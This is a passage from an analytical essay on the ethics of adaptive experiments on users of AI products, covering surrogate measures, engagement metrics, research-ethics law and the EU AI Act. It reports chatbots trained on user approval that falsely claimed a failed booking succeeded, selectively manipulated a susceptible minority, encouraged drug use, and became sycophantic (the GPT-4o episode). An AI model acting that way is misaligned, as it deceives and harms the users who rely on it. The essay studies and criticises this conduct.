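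The purpose of a persuasive message matters. Researchers can honestly disagree about which of two reminders will get more people to take their blood pressure pills. Doctors have already prescribed the pills, so the disagreement is about how best to help. Marketing experts can disagree just as honestly about which message will sell more subscriptions, but their disagreement doesn't show that either message is good for the reader. For a message about how to vote, no profession has the authority to say which outcome is good for the reader.

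The main obstacle to having a panel of AI models do the job is probably that the company seeking permission would choose the models and write their instructions. Lack of knowledge is probably a smaller obstacle, since a strong model may know the research on tutoring better than most teachers do. If the panelists were all instances of one model, their disagreements might be little more than random variation in its output. A panel that an outside body chose and instructed would be more credible, but it would first have to earn the kind of trust that lets a doctor treat a patient outright.

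### A layout, a goodbye and a tutor

Suppose a shopping app moves its search bar from the top of the screen to the bottom for half its users. Clinical equipoise fits this case badly. If every designer prefers the new position, a strict reading of equipoise would forbid keeping a control group on the old one, which is absurd when the worst result is a second or two of irritation. The net-risks test gives a better answer, because a little useful knowledge is enough to justify a tiny loss. Reviewers would still have to check that the change is harmless for everyone, for example that it doesn't make the search bar unusable for blind people with screen readers.

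Suppose a companion chatbot has two ways of responding when a user says goodbye. One version says goodbye back, and the other says it will be lonely or hints at a secret it was about to share. Nobody may know which version leads to longer conversations, so an algorithm could start with even odds. But it is hard to imagine a responsible expert recommending the second version for an ordinary user's sake. By London's principle, if it would be wrong to give an arm to everyone, it is wrong to give it to 1% of users. If the manipulative version does prolong conversations, adaptive allocation will also assign more and more people to it, whereas equal randomisation would at least keep its share fixed.

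The answer could be different for other users. If someone has just mentioned suicide, a crisis counsellor might well want the chatbot to keep them talking until help arrives, and counsellors could reasonably disagree about how to do that. London's test depends on what experts would recommend for the particular person, so agreement about people in crisis doesn't permit trying the same thing on everyone else. Researchers might also have a good reason to study manipulative goodbyes, to measure the harm they do. The net-risks test could allow a short study of that kind with informed volunteers, but it could hardly allow one meant to find the most effective way to stop people leaving.

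AI tutors are the best candidate for clinical equipoise because teachers and education researchers disagree about them and the evidence is mixed. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that eight weeks of teacher-led use of its Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a typical year's progress. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) found that Khan Academy lessons produced similarly small gains with and without an AI tutor in 18 Tennessee middle schools, where students seldom used the tutor. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu et al., 2026) compared sections of the same courses at an American university, across 30 instructors, and found that access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations.

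A school that randomised classes to have a tutor or not could defend both arms, because an informed teacher might choose either and a well-designed trial could help to settle the question. It would be a mistake to insist on a 50/50 split of opinion here, since nobody has counted how many teachers are on each side and a 60/40 split wouldn't matter much.

But the three trials tested different products on different students in different ways. Perhaps tutors help when a teacher leads the sessions and harm when students use them alone. If so, the results don't conflict, and there may be much less uncertainty about any one group than there seems to be overall. The stronger students gained most in Sierra Leone, so even there equipoise might hold for some pupils and not for others. A university that wants to repeat Liu and colleagues' experiment faces Royall's question about Boston. If the earlier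 result applies to its students, the university has some reason to think that access will lower their grades. If the result doesn't apply because circumstances differ, the university needs to explain why anyone else should learn from its own trial. One negative study probably won't end the disagreement, but several similar ones at similar universities might.

Disagreement about whether pupils should have a tutor also doesn't justify testing everything the tutor might try on them. Suppose the system experiments with giving hints, giving full solutions and praising wrong answers to keep pupils cheerful. Teachers might disagree about the first two, but if none of them would praise wrong answers, pupils shouldn't be assigned to that arm, whatever the teachers think of tutors in general.

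The algorithm may also measure something other than what the teachers disagree about. An AI tutor might give more pupils full solutions because pupils finish more exercises that way. Teachers who prefer hints would have no reason to change their minds, since they worry about what pupils can do later on their own. Equipoise would remain, so using both methods would still be permissible. But the experiment would not be settling the disagreement that made it permissible, and the school couldn't tell parents that the changing odds of getting each method were for their children's benefit.

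## What the system counts as a good outcome

Adaptive allocation moves people towards the arm with the higher score, which helps them only if a higher score means they are better off. Medical trials can usually assume this without saying so. In the Michigan trial, another ECMO ball went into the urn each time a baby survived on ECMO, and survival was what the doctors wanted for the baby. The earlier comparisons of allocation rules counted "successes" on the same assumption.

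Online products adapt based on clicks, sales, return visits and thumbs-up. Some measures are fair signs that the user has gained something, such as whether a programmer keeps a suggested edit. But a price test also counts it as a success when a shopper pays more. When the score doesn't match what is good for the user, adapting may still serve the company, but the company can't defend it as a benefit to the people in the experiment.

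### How medicine came to distrust surrogates

A surrogate outcome is a quickly measured quantity that investigators use in place of the outcome that matters. Doctors want to prevent strokes, but strokes can take years to occur, so a drug trial may measure blood pressure after a few weeks instead. Blood pressure is a justified substitute because many large trials found that drugs that lowered it also prevented strokes.

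Irregular heartbeats looked like an equally promising surrogate. In the 1980s doctors knew that people with frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. Drugs such as encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, and many doctors prescribed them in the reasonable belief that this would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested that belief. Its investigators first tried the drugs on each patient, then randomised only those whose extra beats the drugs suppressed to a drug or a placebo, so the surrogate had already improved in everyone they randomised. They reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1991 that 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide died over an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

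Extra beats did predict death, but the drugs could also cause fatal rhythms of their own, which nobody could detect by counting extra beats. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice had stated what a perfect surrogate would need. If *Z* is the treatment, *S* the surrogate and *T* the true outcome, then

P(*T* | *S*, *Z*) = P(*T* | *S*).

This condition means that once we know a patient's surrogate result, also knowing which treatment the patient had doesn't help us predict the true outcome. That is a much stronger requirement than a correlation between *S* and *T*, and the heart drugs fell far short of it.

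Adaptive trials are especially likely to rely on surrogates because they need results early. I-SPY 2 is a breast cancer trial that Robertson and colleagues count among the best-known users of adaptive allocation. It adjusts patients' odds of getting each treatment according to whether earlier patients had any invasive tumour left at surgery, since survival would take years to measure. Software companies also adapt to early results, such as clicks. But cancer researchers usually keep following patients to find out how long they live, while a company that adapts to clicks may never find out what happened to its users afterwards.

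### Adapting on the wrong measure

In the simulations that Robertson and colleagues ran, one arm succeeded 25% of the time and the other 35%. Let a "success" now be a user who comes back the next day, and suppose that the more engaging version is the harmful one, perhaps because it keeps people up at night. The simulated allocations stay the same, but they now look like this:

| Rule | People given the harmful version, out of 200 | Out of 654 |
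|---|---|---|
| Equal randomisation | 100 | 327 |
| Failure-minimising | 109 | 355 |
| Tempered Thompson (growing *c*) | 125 | 463 |
| Thompson sampling | 148 | 558 |

When the score is wrong, the rules that would help participants most under a correct score harm them most. The 14% of small trials in which Thompson sampling heavily favored the version that is worse by the score now turn out better for participants, because that version is the less harmful one. A bigger experiment raises the harmful version's share from 74% to 85%, because extra data make the estimates more accurate but don't correct the objective. If the heart-drug investigators had adapted assignments based on extra heartbeats and ended with 85% of their 1,498 patients on the drugs, about 114 patients would have died at the observed death rates, instead of 89.

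The lopsided groups also make the harm harder to detect, since a split of 558 to 96 about doubles the variance of any comparison.

When people have written both versions beforehand, most of the damage comes from the choice of measure, whichever rule the company uses to allocate them. In a test of two versions, the allocation rule can at most double the number of people who get the harmful one, from half to all of them. If the company tests with equal randomisation and then launches the more engaging version, everyone else in the horizon gets the harmful version anyway. But when a system writes its own variants, the measure also shapes what it writes next, and later variants can be worse than anything in the first test.

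### What A/B Agent's formula leaves out

Kuaishou's A/B Agent, which writes and tests its own changes to a shopping feed, has an explicit definition of a good result. Jiang and colleagues give each strategy a utility of

*U* = Σ *w*<sub>j</sub>*ρ*<sub>j</sub>Δ<sub>j</sub> − *λ* Σ *w*<sub>k</sub> max(0, −*ρ*<sub>k</sub>Δ<sub>k</sub>).

The first sum runs over the core measures and the second over the guardrails, where only losses count. Each Δ is the change in a measure relative to the control group, and each *w* is the importance of that measure. The confidence weight *ρ* lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks noisy results, while *λ* sets how heavily guardrail losses count.

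Shrinking a noisy gain is sensible, but shrinking a noisy loss is incautious because it discounts a possible harm that the test was too short to confirm. In the agent's second round, sales value rose by 2.566% and the four guardrails fell by a combined 1.370 percentage points, none of them conclusively. If, for illustration, *λ* and every *w* equal 1 and the sales gain counts in full, the strategy scores 1.20 when the guardrail losses also count in full and 1.88 when uncertainty halves them. A large enough sales gain can also outweigh any guardrail losses in this score, although the agent still moves to a different idea when a guardrail worsens.

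The choice of measures matters more than the arithmetic. The four guardrails, which cover watch time and sales elsewhere on the platform, protect Kuaishou's other business from the experiment. The formula leaves out refunds, complaints, debt and regret. A strategy that helped shoppers find what they wanted and close the app sooner would lose points for reducing watch time.

Jiang and colleagues also tested an AI judge's scores for strategies against the results of live tests. The "correctness" score had a correlation of 0.742 with those results, and they classed a strategy as positive if it improved the core measure. This is useful evidence that the judge can predict what will sell, but not that it can recognise a strategy that is good for shoppers. Kuaishou could add refunds or shoppers' later ratings to the second sum without changing the formula's structure.

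### The GPT-4o update

The most public case of a misleading score involved ChatGPT, though people made the decisions in that case. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update to GPT-4o, completed on 25 April 2025, made the chatbot *sycophantic*, meaning it aimed to please users at the expense of honesty or good advice. As well as flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

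The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and fresh data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence:

- Offline tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, but none of those it required for a launch measured sycophancy.
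- In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new version.
- Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

OpenAI sided with the users who had tried the new version, and later called this the wrong decision. By Sunday 27 April, its staff could see from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. They changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to the company's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

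*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation reprinted by Khaleej Times, adds that users of the version known internally as HH were more likely to come back daily, according to four employees. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going. The Decoder's summary of the investigation says that daily and weekly return rates had become the main measures of success for ChatGPT.

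A larger A/B test would only have made OpenAI surer that users liked the model. The useful warning came from people who were assessing something other than whether users liked it. An automated system that launched whatever won the test could not have taken that warning into account. In this case, the managers heard the warning and launched anyway. Afterwards, OpenAI said it would let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests looked good.

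### Do people reward what is bad for them?

Larger studies suggest that the tendency behind the episode is common, rather than the result of a freak combination of changes. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared 11 leading models with people and found that the models affirmed users' actions 50% more often, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone. Sycophantic replies also made people trust the models more. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for well-being, explains how this could become dangerous. If raters reward affirmation, a model may learn to treat comforting someone and agreeing with them as the same thing, but a frightened user who is losing touch with reality needs comfort without agreement.

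*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from real use. It examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for "disempowerment potential", meaning a risk that the conversation would distort the user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgments or lead to actions at odds with the user's values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

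A separate sample covered over 500,000 interactions that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received thumbs-up more often than average. Where there were signs that harm had actually occurred, users who had sent messages written by the AI and regretted them gave lower ratings than average, but users who had apparently adopted false beliefs gave higher ones. People can report a harm only if they notice it, and someone who has come to believe a conspiracy theory usually hasn't noticed that the belief is false.

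This doesn't show that the risky replies caused the high ratings. Users rated whole conversations, nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply, and people who leave ratings may not be typical users. Some may also like to defer, which Sharma and colleagues don't regard as harmful in itself. Still, a system that adapted to these ratings would be rewarded for risky replies in the very conversations where users had most to lose.

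### Manipulation learned from feedback

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of such an incentive in an early experiment, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They had a small, safety-trained chatbot talk to simulated users, played by other language models, who gave its replies good or bad feedback. They trained the chatbot on this feedback, had the new version talk to the users, and repeated the process.

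In one task the chatbot had to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and gave poor feedback when the chatbot admitted it, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Williams and colleagues then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The lying stopped, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for instance by asking whether they wanted to go in such weather. In a therapy task it learned to encourage drug use and theft when users wanted it to.

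The chatbot learned to manipulate users even when only 2% of the simulated users would reward it for doing so. It encouraged harmful behaviour in those users and behaved properly with the other 98%. An example with invented numbers shows why so small a minority is enough. Suppose manipulative replies earn a thumbs-up from 90% of susceptible users and 20% of everyone else, while honest replies earn one from 50% of susceptible users and 60% of everyone else. If the chatbot can tell the two groups apart, it gets the most approval by manipulating susceptible users and being honest with everyone else, however few susceptible users there are.

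| Policy | Overall thumbs-up rate |
|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 59.8% |
| Manipulative with everyone | 21.4% |
| Manipulative only with the susceptible 2% | 60.6% |

An allocation algorithm that chose one version for all users would soon drop the manipulative one, but a model that can tell users apart scores highest by manipulating a few of them. Separate allocation for each group was a remedy earlier, when a minority did better with a different version. With the wrong objective, it becomes a way to single out the minority. Harm to so few users is also hard to see in an average. If the chatbot halved the well-being of 2% of users and left the rest unharmed, the average would fall by only 1%. In this experiment, the trained models often scored much the same as before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

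Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment shows what a model can learn if such users exist, not how many do. The model was also tiny by current standards. Later work has made the worry broader without settling how serious it is in deployed products. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over simulated audiences and measured what else changed:

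| Setting | Gain | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| Selling | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation |

This happened even when El and Zou told the models to stay truthful.

Sharma and colleagues got a more reassuring result when they tested a preference model, which scores replies during training, on 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies. Anthropic had trained the model to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Choosing the replies it scored highest barely changed the rate of disempowering ones. Training a preference model on more than user approval seems to remove most of the incentive to disempower users, though in this test it didn't create an incentive to avoid doing so.

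### Harms that arrive late

An adaptive system needs early outcomes, so it misses most slow harms. A chatbot that gradually made people lonelier would pass both a test of one or two days, like A/B Agent's, and a seven-day test, like those Meta ran on its social characters.

Researchers can measure slower effects if they keep the product unchanged during the study. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a trial that randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to chatbots that acted, to different degrees, as if they wanted a personal relationship. The researchers set the degree by adding or subtracting a pattern in the model's internal activity, and checked in advance that its language stayed coherent. Participants talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The trial also randomized whether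 they discussed emotional or political topics and whether the model had memory of earlier conversations, so the researchers could separate the effects of relationship-seeking, topic and memory.

That design depends on each person staying with one version for a month. At Cursor's pace, programmers would go through about 336 versions of Tab in four weeks. If their skills declined over the month, comparing successive versions wouldn't show it, because everyone would have used nearly all of them. Cursor would need a separate group who used a frozen model or none.

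Some slow harms may also depend on a series of individually harmless steps. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes a hypothetical person who keeps discussing a personal conflict with a chatbot. Agreeable replies bring the person back, each visit reveals something more private, and eventually the system has enough information to steer the person's choices. The paper offers this as a mechanism to test, and the studies it cites don't establish the whole sequence. Sharma and colleagues couldn't test it either, because they analysed conversations one at a time.

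### Systems that change the preferences they are scored on

A recommendation system can improve its ratings by changing what users like, whereas a drug can't improve its survival figures by changing what patients value. Williams and colleagues explain that training a system to maximise a signal rewards it for influencing the signal's source, which in this case is a person. The danger extends beyond chatbots. *Barriers for Academic Data Science Research*, by Greene, Martens and Shmueli, describes platforms' use of reinforcement learning as a form of behaviour modification and cites experiments in which such systems induced people to behave as the designers had chosen.

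Suppose a viewer would rate documentaries 7 out of 10 and angry political clips 5, but after a month of the clips would rate them 8 and documentaries 4. A system that maximises only the next rating will show documentaries, but one trained to maximise ratings over a year will do better with the clips, because one month at 5 and eleven at 8 give an average of 7.75 rather than 7.

The obvious remedy for slow harms is to reward long-term satisfaction, which OpenAI promised to weigh heavily after the GPT-4o episode. That should penalise flattery that users later regret, but it could also reward a system for making users easier to satisfy. It is uncertain whether current training methods would find such strategies. When Williams and colleagues trained over conversations of up to ten steps, the training was unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly compared with one or two steps.

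It is also hard to say what has gone wrong in the viewer's case. In January the viewer valued the clips at 5 and the documentaries they replaced at 7, so the year was a loss by those tastes. It was a gain by the viewer's tastes in December, when the clips were worth 8 and the documentaries 4. If we judge by the earlier tastes, we have to condemn every music teacher who got a bored pupil to love opera, but if we judge by the later ones, we have to approve any change in tastes that was thorough enough.

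How the change came about seems to matter more than its direction. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* distinguishes persuasion, which can benefit people by giving them good reasons to change their minds, from manipulation, which exploits a weakness or hides its purpose. Sharma and colleagues ask whether the person's beliefs are accurate, whether the value judgments are the person's own and whether the actions fit those values. These tests clearly rule out a chatbot that wins approval by confirming a delusion. They are less decisive about the angry clips, since the clips may all be accurate and the viewer now sincerely prefers them. It would help to know whether the viewer would have agreed in January to a year of these clips, knowing what effect they would have.

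### Whether engagement is evidence of benefit

Companies can reply that people don't usually keep returning to things that are bad for them, and that anyone who says otherwise is claiming to know users' interests better than users do. This is a serious objection, because people are often good judges of whether a product helps them, and researchers who dislike a popular product may only have different tastes.

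The reply also doesn't need engagement to be a perfect measure. Suppose that, across all the versions a system might try, engagement and benefit both follow bell curves and have a correlation of *r*. If the system tries *N* versions and keeps the most engaging, the expected benefit of the winner is

*r* × *m*<sub>N</sub>

standard deviations above the average version, where *m*<sub>N</sub> is the expected highest of *N* draws from a standard bell curve. It is 0.56 for two versions, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. A modest correlation of 0.3 therefore gives a gain of 0.75 standard deviations after a hundred tries. With a correlation of −0.3, the same search gives a loss of 0.75. So everything depends on whether *r* is positive, and on whether it stays positive among the versions that the search reaches.

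Meta's heart-emoji experiment shows how a measure of good outcomes can stop being informative once models are trained on it. Han and colleagues had good reasons for choosing hearts. Users who gave a ten-point higher share of hearts on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, and hearts generally correlated with helpfulness. But in past conversations, messages containing "bye" were also twice as likely as others to get a heart, presumably because people gave hearts at the end of a pleasant chat. Models trained on hearts therefore learned to add needless goodbyes. They also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

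Hearts were also a poor guide to safety and helpfulness. Users rarely gave them to a chatbot that refused a request, even when refusing was right, and the safety score fell as the weight on hearts rose. With the heaviest weight, the helpfulness score fell by 16%. Only about one message in a thousand received a heart, so hearts were probably unrepresentative of what users did overall. The check against return visits compared one surrogate with another, since coming back in the second week isn't a benefit either.

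*Quality Over Clicks* (Sun, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes an Alibaba shopping assistant trained to suggest questions that it could answer, that were factually sound and that moved the conversation forward. The training avoided rewarding clicks directly, partly because a misleading or unanswerable suggestion can still attract them. Compared with a version trained by reinforcement learning without the full method, the assistant raised a measure of chat activity by 6.81% and orders by 8.47%. Better suggestions can therefore increase engagement, but so can flattery and false urgency, so a rise in engagement doesn't show that the suggestions have improved. If anything, the result weakens the commercial case for adapting on clicks, because Alibaba aimed at quality and still sold more.

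Engagement is most convincing as a sign of a good outcome when users can judge the result soon, know what they were trying to do and can easily go elsewhere. A programmer whose code fails will find out and blame the tool. Engagement is least convincing for emotional support, medical worries and flattery, where the person may never learn that the advice was bad. These uses overlap with the conversations in which Meta's hearts rose most. A company could find out whether engagement is a good measure for its product by following some randomly assigned users for months and asking or testing whether they got what they came for. Trials of this kind, which measured both the quick result and the one that mattered, justified doctors' trust in blood pressure and ended their trust in suppressing extra heartbeats.

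## When learning from users counts as research on them

A company that follows randomly assigned users for months to learn whether its product benefits them is doing something very close to medical research. A hospital study of this kind would normally need an ethics committee's approval and the patients' consent. Yet the company also changes the product every week without asking anyone, and records how users respond. These count as different kinds of activity in research ethics largely because of a distinction that an American commission made in the 1970s.

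### The line between research and practice

Congress set up the commission that wrote *The Belmont Report* after the public learned that the US Public Health Service had spent four decades observing untreated syphilis in Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama. The report separates practice from research by purpose. In practice, a doctor tries only to help a particular patient, by means that have a reasonable chance of working. In research, an investigator tests a hypothesis to produce generalisable knowledge, usually under a written protocol. A treatment doesn't count as research just because it is new, so a surgeon can improvise without doing research, but the commission wanted doctors to study radically new procedures formally and early.

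Research and practice often happen together, as when a trial treats patients with the drug it is testing. The commission held that any element of research in such cases is enough to require review. Beauchamp and Saghai (2012), in *The historical foundations of the research-practice distinction in bioethics*, call this way of dividing medicine a "segregation model". They add that the commission never concluded that ordinary practice needs no oversight. Its members leaned towards more oversight but held back from proposing new rules, largely for political reasons.

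In an equally randomised trial, the random assignment is clearly research, because no doctor would choose a treatment by tossing a coin. Adaptive allocation makes research harder to tell apart from ordinary care. In the earlier example of Thompson sampling, the ninth person had a 0.90 probability of getting A. A doctor going by the same results would also have prescribed A, so most people in that position get the treatment they would have got in ordinary care, and their results still go into the data. Cursor's Tab has no separate research step. Each suggestion is part of the service, and the programmer's reaction to it can be used in the next round of training.

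If any element of research makes an activity count as research, all of the 400 million requests a day to Cursor's Tab need review by an ethics board. Hardly any of them need it if research must be the main purpose, because Cursor wants to improve its editor, not develop a theory of programming. Neither test depends on whether the programmer is at any risk.

### Learning health systems

This problem arose in medicine over a checklist. In the early 2000s the intensive-care doctor Peter Pronovost and colleagues got more than 100 intensive care units in Michigan to follow a few simple steps when inserting catheters, such as washing hands, and to record infections. Infection rates fell by up to two thirds. In 2007 the federal office that protects research subjects found that the project was research and should have had a full ethics review. Data collection stopped until the office allowed it to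 resume the following year. Any of the hospitals could have adopted the checklist without asking anyone if it hadn't systematically counted infections.

A learning health system collects evidence from routine care and uses it to improve that care. *An Ethics Framework for a Learning Health Care System* (2013), by the bioethicist Ruth Faden, Pronovost and others, argues that the label "research" is a poor guide to how much protection a patient needs. Many ordinary treatments are risky and have little evidence behind them, and a lot of research adds no risk.

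They would replace the line with seven obligations. Among other things, a health system should respect patients' rights, give each patient the best care it can, avoid burdens that don't serve the patient's treatment, reduce unjust inequalities in health and keep learning from what it does. Patients have an obligation to help improve care. On this view, a randomised comparison of two standard blood pressure pills might need less scrutiny than it gets today, and a surgeon's untested favourite operation might need more.

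The objection is that doctors and investigators have different aims, and that patients need to know which one they are dealing with. Franklin Miller and Howard Brody, who would replace equipoise with limits on risk, build their research ethics on this difference. A doctor who randomises a patient has let a protocol determine the treatment, even if both treatments are standard. A hospital that calls this care may easily forget that the patient never agreed to it. An outsider can also apply the old distinction between research and care fairly easily, whereas an institution that judges itself by seven broad and sometimes conflicting obligations can more easily excuse itself.

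Faden and colleagues seem to have the better case in hospitals, since the Michigan episode shows the line between research and care getting in the way of patients' interests. But their argument applies poorly to software companies. Without that line, patients would still have doctors with a professional duty to look after them, while shoppers would mostly have to rely on the terms of service. The duty to contribute also assumes that patients share in what the system learns, but A/B Agent stores its findings in Kuaishou's private records.

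### Whom American law covers

The Common Rule, a regulation on human research shared by most US federal departments, turned the Belmont line into law. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A separate clause, *To what does this policy apply?*, limits the rule to research that a federal department conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. So a university with a federal grant has to follow the Common Rule, while a company testing its own product with its own money generally doesn't.

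Some research by companies is still regulated. The Food and Drug Administration has its own rules for trials of drugs and medical devices, including those run by companies. Maryland requires anyone who does research on human subjects to follow the federal rules, whoever pays for it.

In Facebook's best-known experiment, the company changed the news feeds of 689,003 users for a week in January 2012, showing some of them fewer of their friends' cheerful posts and others fewer gloomy ones. Those who saw fewer cheerful posts used about 0.1% fewer positive words in their own. The effect was tiny, but the article that Adam Kramer and colleagues published in 2014 caused an outcry because the users hadn't known they were in an experiment. A Cornell University professor co-wrote the article, but Cornell's ethics board had decided that the study was outside its remit because Facebook had run the experiment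 for internal purposes.

Even a company that the rule covers could say that it was improving a product, not seeking generalisable knowledge. A/B Agent blurs that distinction because it records the conditions in which each change worked, so that it can apply the lesson to other shoppers later. This is generalising, but only within Kuaishou, and ethics boards often take "generalisable" to mean useful outside the institution. Publishing the results makes an experiment look more like research, so a company that keeps them secret is less likely to face questions.

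Publication doesn't guarantee ethical review either. In *Human Participants in AI Research*, McKee (2023) used a language model to search the proceedings of two large AI conferences for papers that collected original data from people. Only 26% of those papers reported an independent ethics review, and 18% reported getting participants' consent. Some researchers may have obtained both without reporting it.

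The legal scholar Linnet Taylor, in *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation* in Issues in Science and Technology, wants regulators to widen the definition of experimentation to include software that companies release in "continual beta" and observe as people use it. This would close the gap, but a definition that wide would also cover a shopping app that moves its search bar, so regulators would still need a way to pick out the experiments that matter.

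### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates tests on people according to what the system is for, regardless of who pays. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the text as amended in July 2026. Article 60 covers tests of "high-risk" systems on people in real-world conditions before the provider puts the system on the market. High-risk uses include judging what pupils have learned in order to steer their lessons, assigning work based on workers' behaviour, and assessing people for credit or public benefits. Ordinary shopping feeds, code editors and companion chatbots are not on the list.

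A provider that wants to run such a test has to meet these conditions, among others:

- It submits a testing plan to the national authority, which has to approve it. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved wherever national law allows that.
- It registers the test in an EU database.
- It ends the test within six months, or twelve if it notifies the authority and explains why it needs longer.
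- It gets informed consent from the subjects beforehand. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason or suffering for it, and can ask for the deletion of their data.
- It puts qualified people in charge, and makes sure that they can reverse or disregard whatever the system predicts, recommends or decides.
- It reports serious incidents, and suspends or ends the test if it can't deal with them at once. It is liable for any damage.

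Article 61 sets out what subjects must be told before they agree, including the purpose of the test, any inconvenience, how long they will take part, their right to refuse or leave, how to get a decision reversed, and whom to contact. They also get a dated copy of their consent.

The Act exempts some tests from some or all of these conditions. Police may test a system without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but the test must then have no negative effect on the subjects. The Act doesn't apply at all to AI built and used solely for scientific research. A new Article 60a lets member states allow tests of AI in cars, aircraft and machinery under their own frameworks. Those frameworks must keep the consent requirement but may drop the requirement that decisions be reversible, presumably because nobody can undo a car's braking.

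The largest exemption comes from the definition of a test. A test must be temporary, help the provider check the system against the Act, and come before launch. A tutor that keeps experimenting on pupils after launch is not in a "test", however much it learns from them, so Articles 60 and 61 don't require anyone's consent. Data protection law still applies, and the Act's other duties for high-risk systems will too, once they take effect.

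The amendment, which the EU published as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), opened Article 60 to AI in regulated products such as toys and medical devices. It also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems and left the testing rules where they were:

| Part of the Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on manipulative AI that causes significant harm (Article 5) | 2 February 2025 |
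| Real-world testing and consent (Articles 60 and 61) | 2 August 2026 |
| Main duties for high-risk uses, such as education and employment | 2 December 2027 |
| Main duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

On a plain reading, a company that wants to try a lesson-steering tutor on a few classes before launching it needs an approved plan and the consent of everyone in the test. Oddly, until December 2027 a company that simply sells the tutor to every school needs neither, and doesn't have to meet the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems. After that, launching the tutor will be much harder, but it still won't require the pupils' consent.

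### The case for testing without asking

Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist and legal scholar, thinks that this sort of asymmetry is a mistake. She made the case in *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* (2015), written after the outcry over Facebook. Her argument runs roughly like this:

1. A company may give everyone version A without asking them.
2. It may also give everyone version B without asking them.
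3. In an A/B test, each person gets either A or B, so nobody gets anything that the company couldn't have given them anyway.
4. The test also shows which version is better, which an untested launch doesn't.
5. So anyone who accepts both launches has no good reason to object to the test.

Meyer calls the tendency to object anyway the "A/B illusion". Facebook was already deciding by algorithm which posts each user saw. Some people worried that friends' good news made users feel left out, and others worried that gloomy posts made users gloomy. Nobody knew who was right, and any effect the feed had was already reaching every user. The experiment slightly changed some users' feeds for a week to find out.

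This is a powerful argument, and it has the same structure as London's defence of unequal odds, which holds that if a doctor may give a patient B outright, then a lottery may include B. But London's doctor may prescribe B because some responsible experts think it is good for such patients, whereas a company may launch B in the weaker sense that no law forbids it and nobody would stop it. If Meyer's first two steps use "may" only in this weaker sense, the conclusion is just as weak. A manipulative goodbye that would be wrong to launch is also wrong to test, even if launching and testing it are both legal.

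Some tests also have features that neither launch would have. A shop may charge everyone $3.99 for crackers, or everyone $4.89, but if it charges both prices at once, the shoppers who pay more have a complaint they wouldn't have under either single price. Launches are also easier to notice. When a product changes for everyone, users can discuss the change and protest, but volunteers had to fill identical baskets at the same moment to expose Instacart's price tests. Meyer could reply that these are reasons to avoid price tests and to disclose experiments in general, not objections to randomising itself. That seems right, but most companies don't disclose their experiments.

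The second step can fail even when people design the versions. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid revealed that it had taken pairs of users whom its algorithm rated a 30% match and told them that they were a 90% match, to see whether the number itself made people get on. OkCupid chose that version because it was informative. No dating site would tell all its badly matched users that they were ideal for each other, so OkCupid can't argue that these users might have got that version anyway.

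### Whether people object to the test itself

Meyer and colleagues then looked for the A/B illusion in 16 studies with 5,873 participants, reported in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (2019). One scenario, like the Michigan project, was about preventing catheter infections. A hospital director could print a safety checklist on doctors' badges or put it on posters. Some participants read that the director chose badges for everyone, others that the director chose posters, and others that the director randomly assigned patients to one or the other and would keep whichever worked better. Each participant then rated how appropriate the decision was.

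In many of the nine domains tested, from healthcare to the design of self-driving cars, people rated the experiment as less appropriate than either policy it compared. Education and scientific literacy made no difference. Some participants seemed to think that a director needs consent to impose a policy on half the patients but not on all of them. Some seemed to think that experts should already know what works. Neither belief explained the whole effect.

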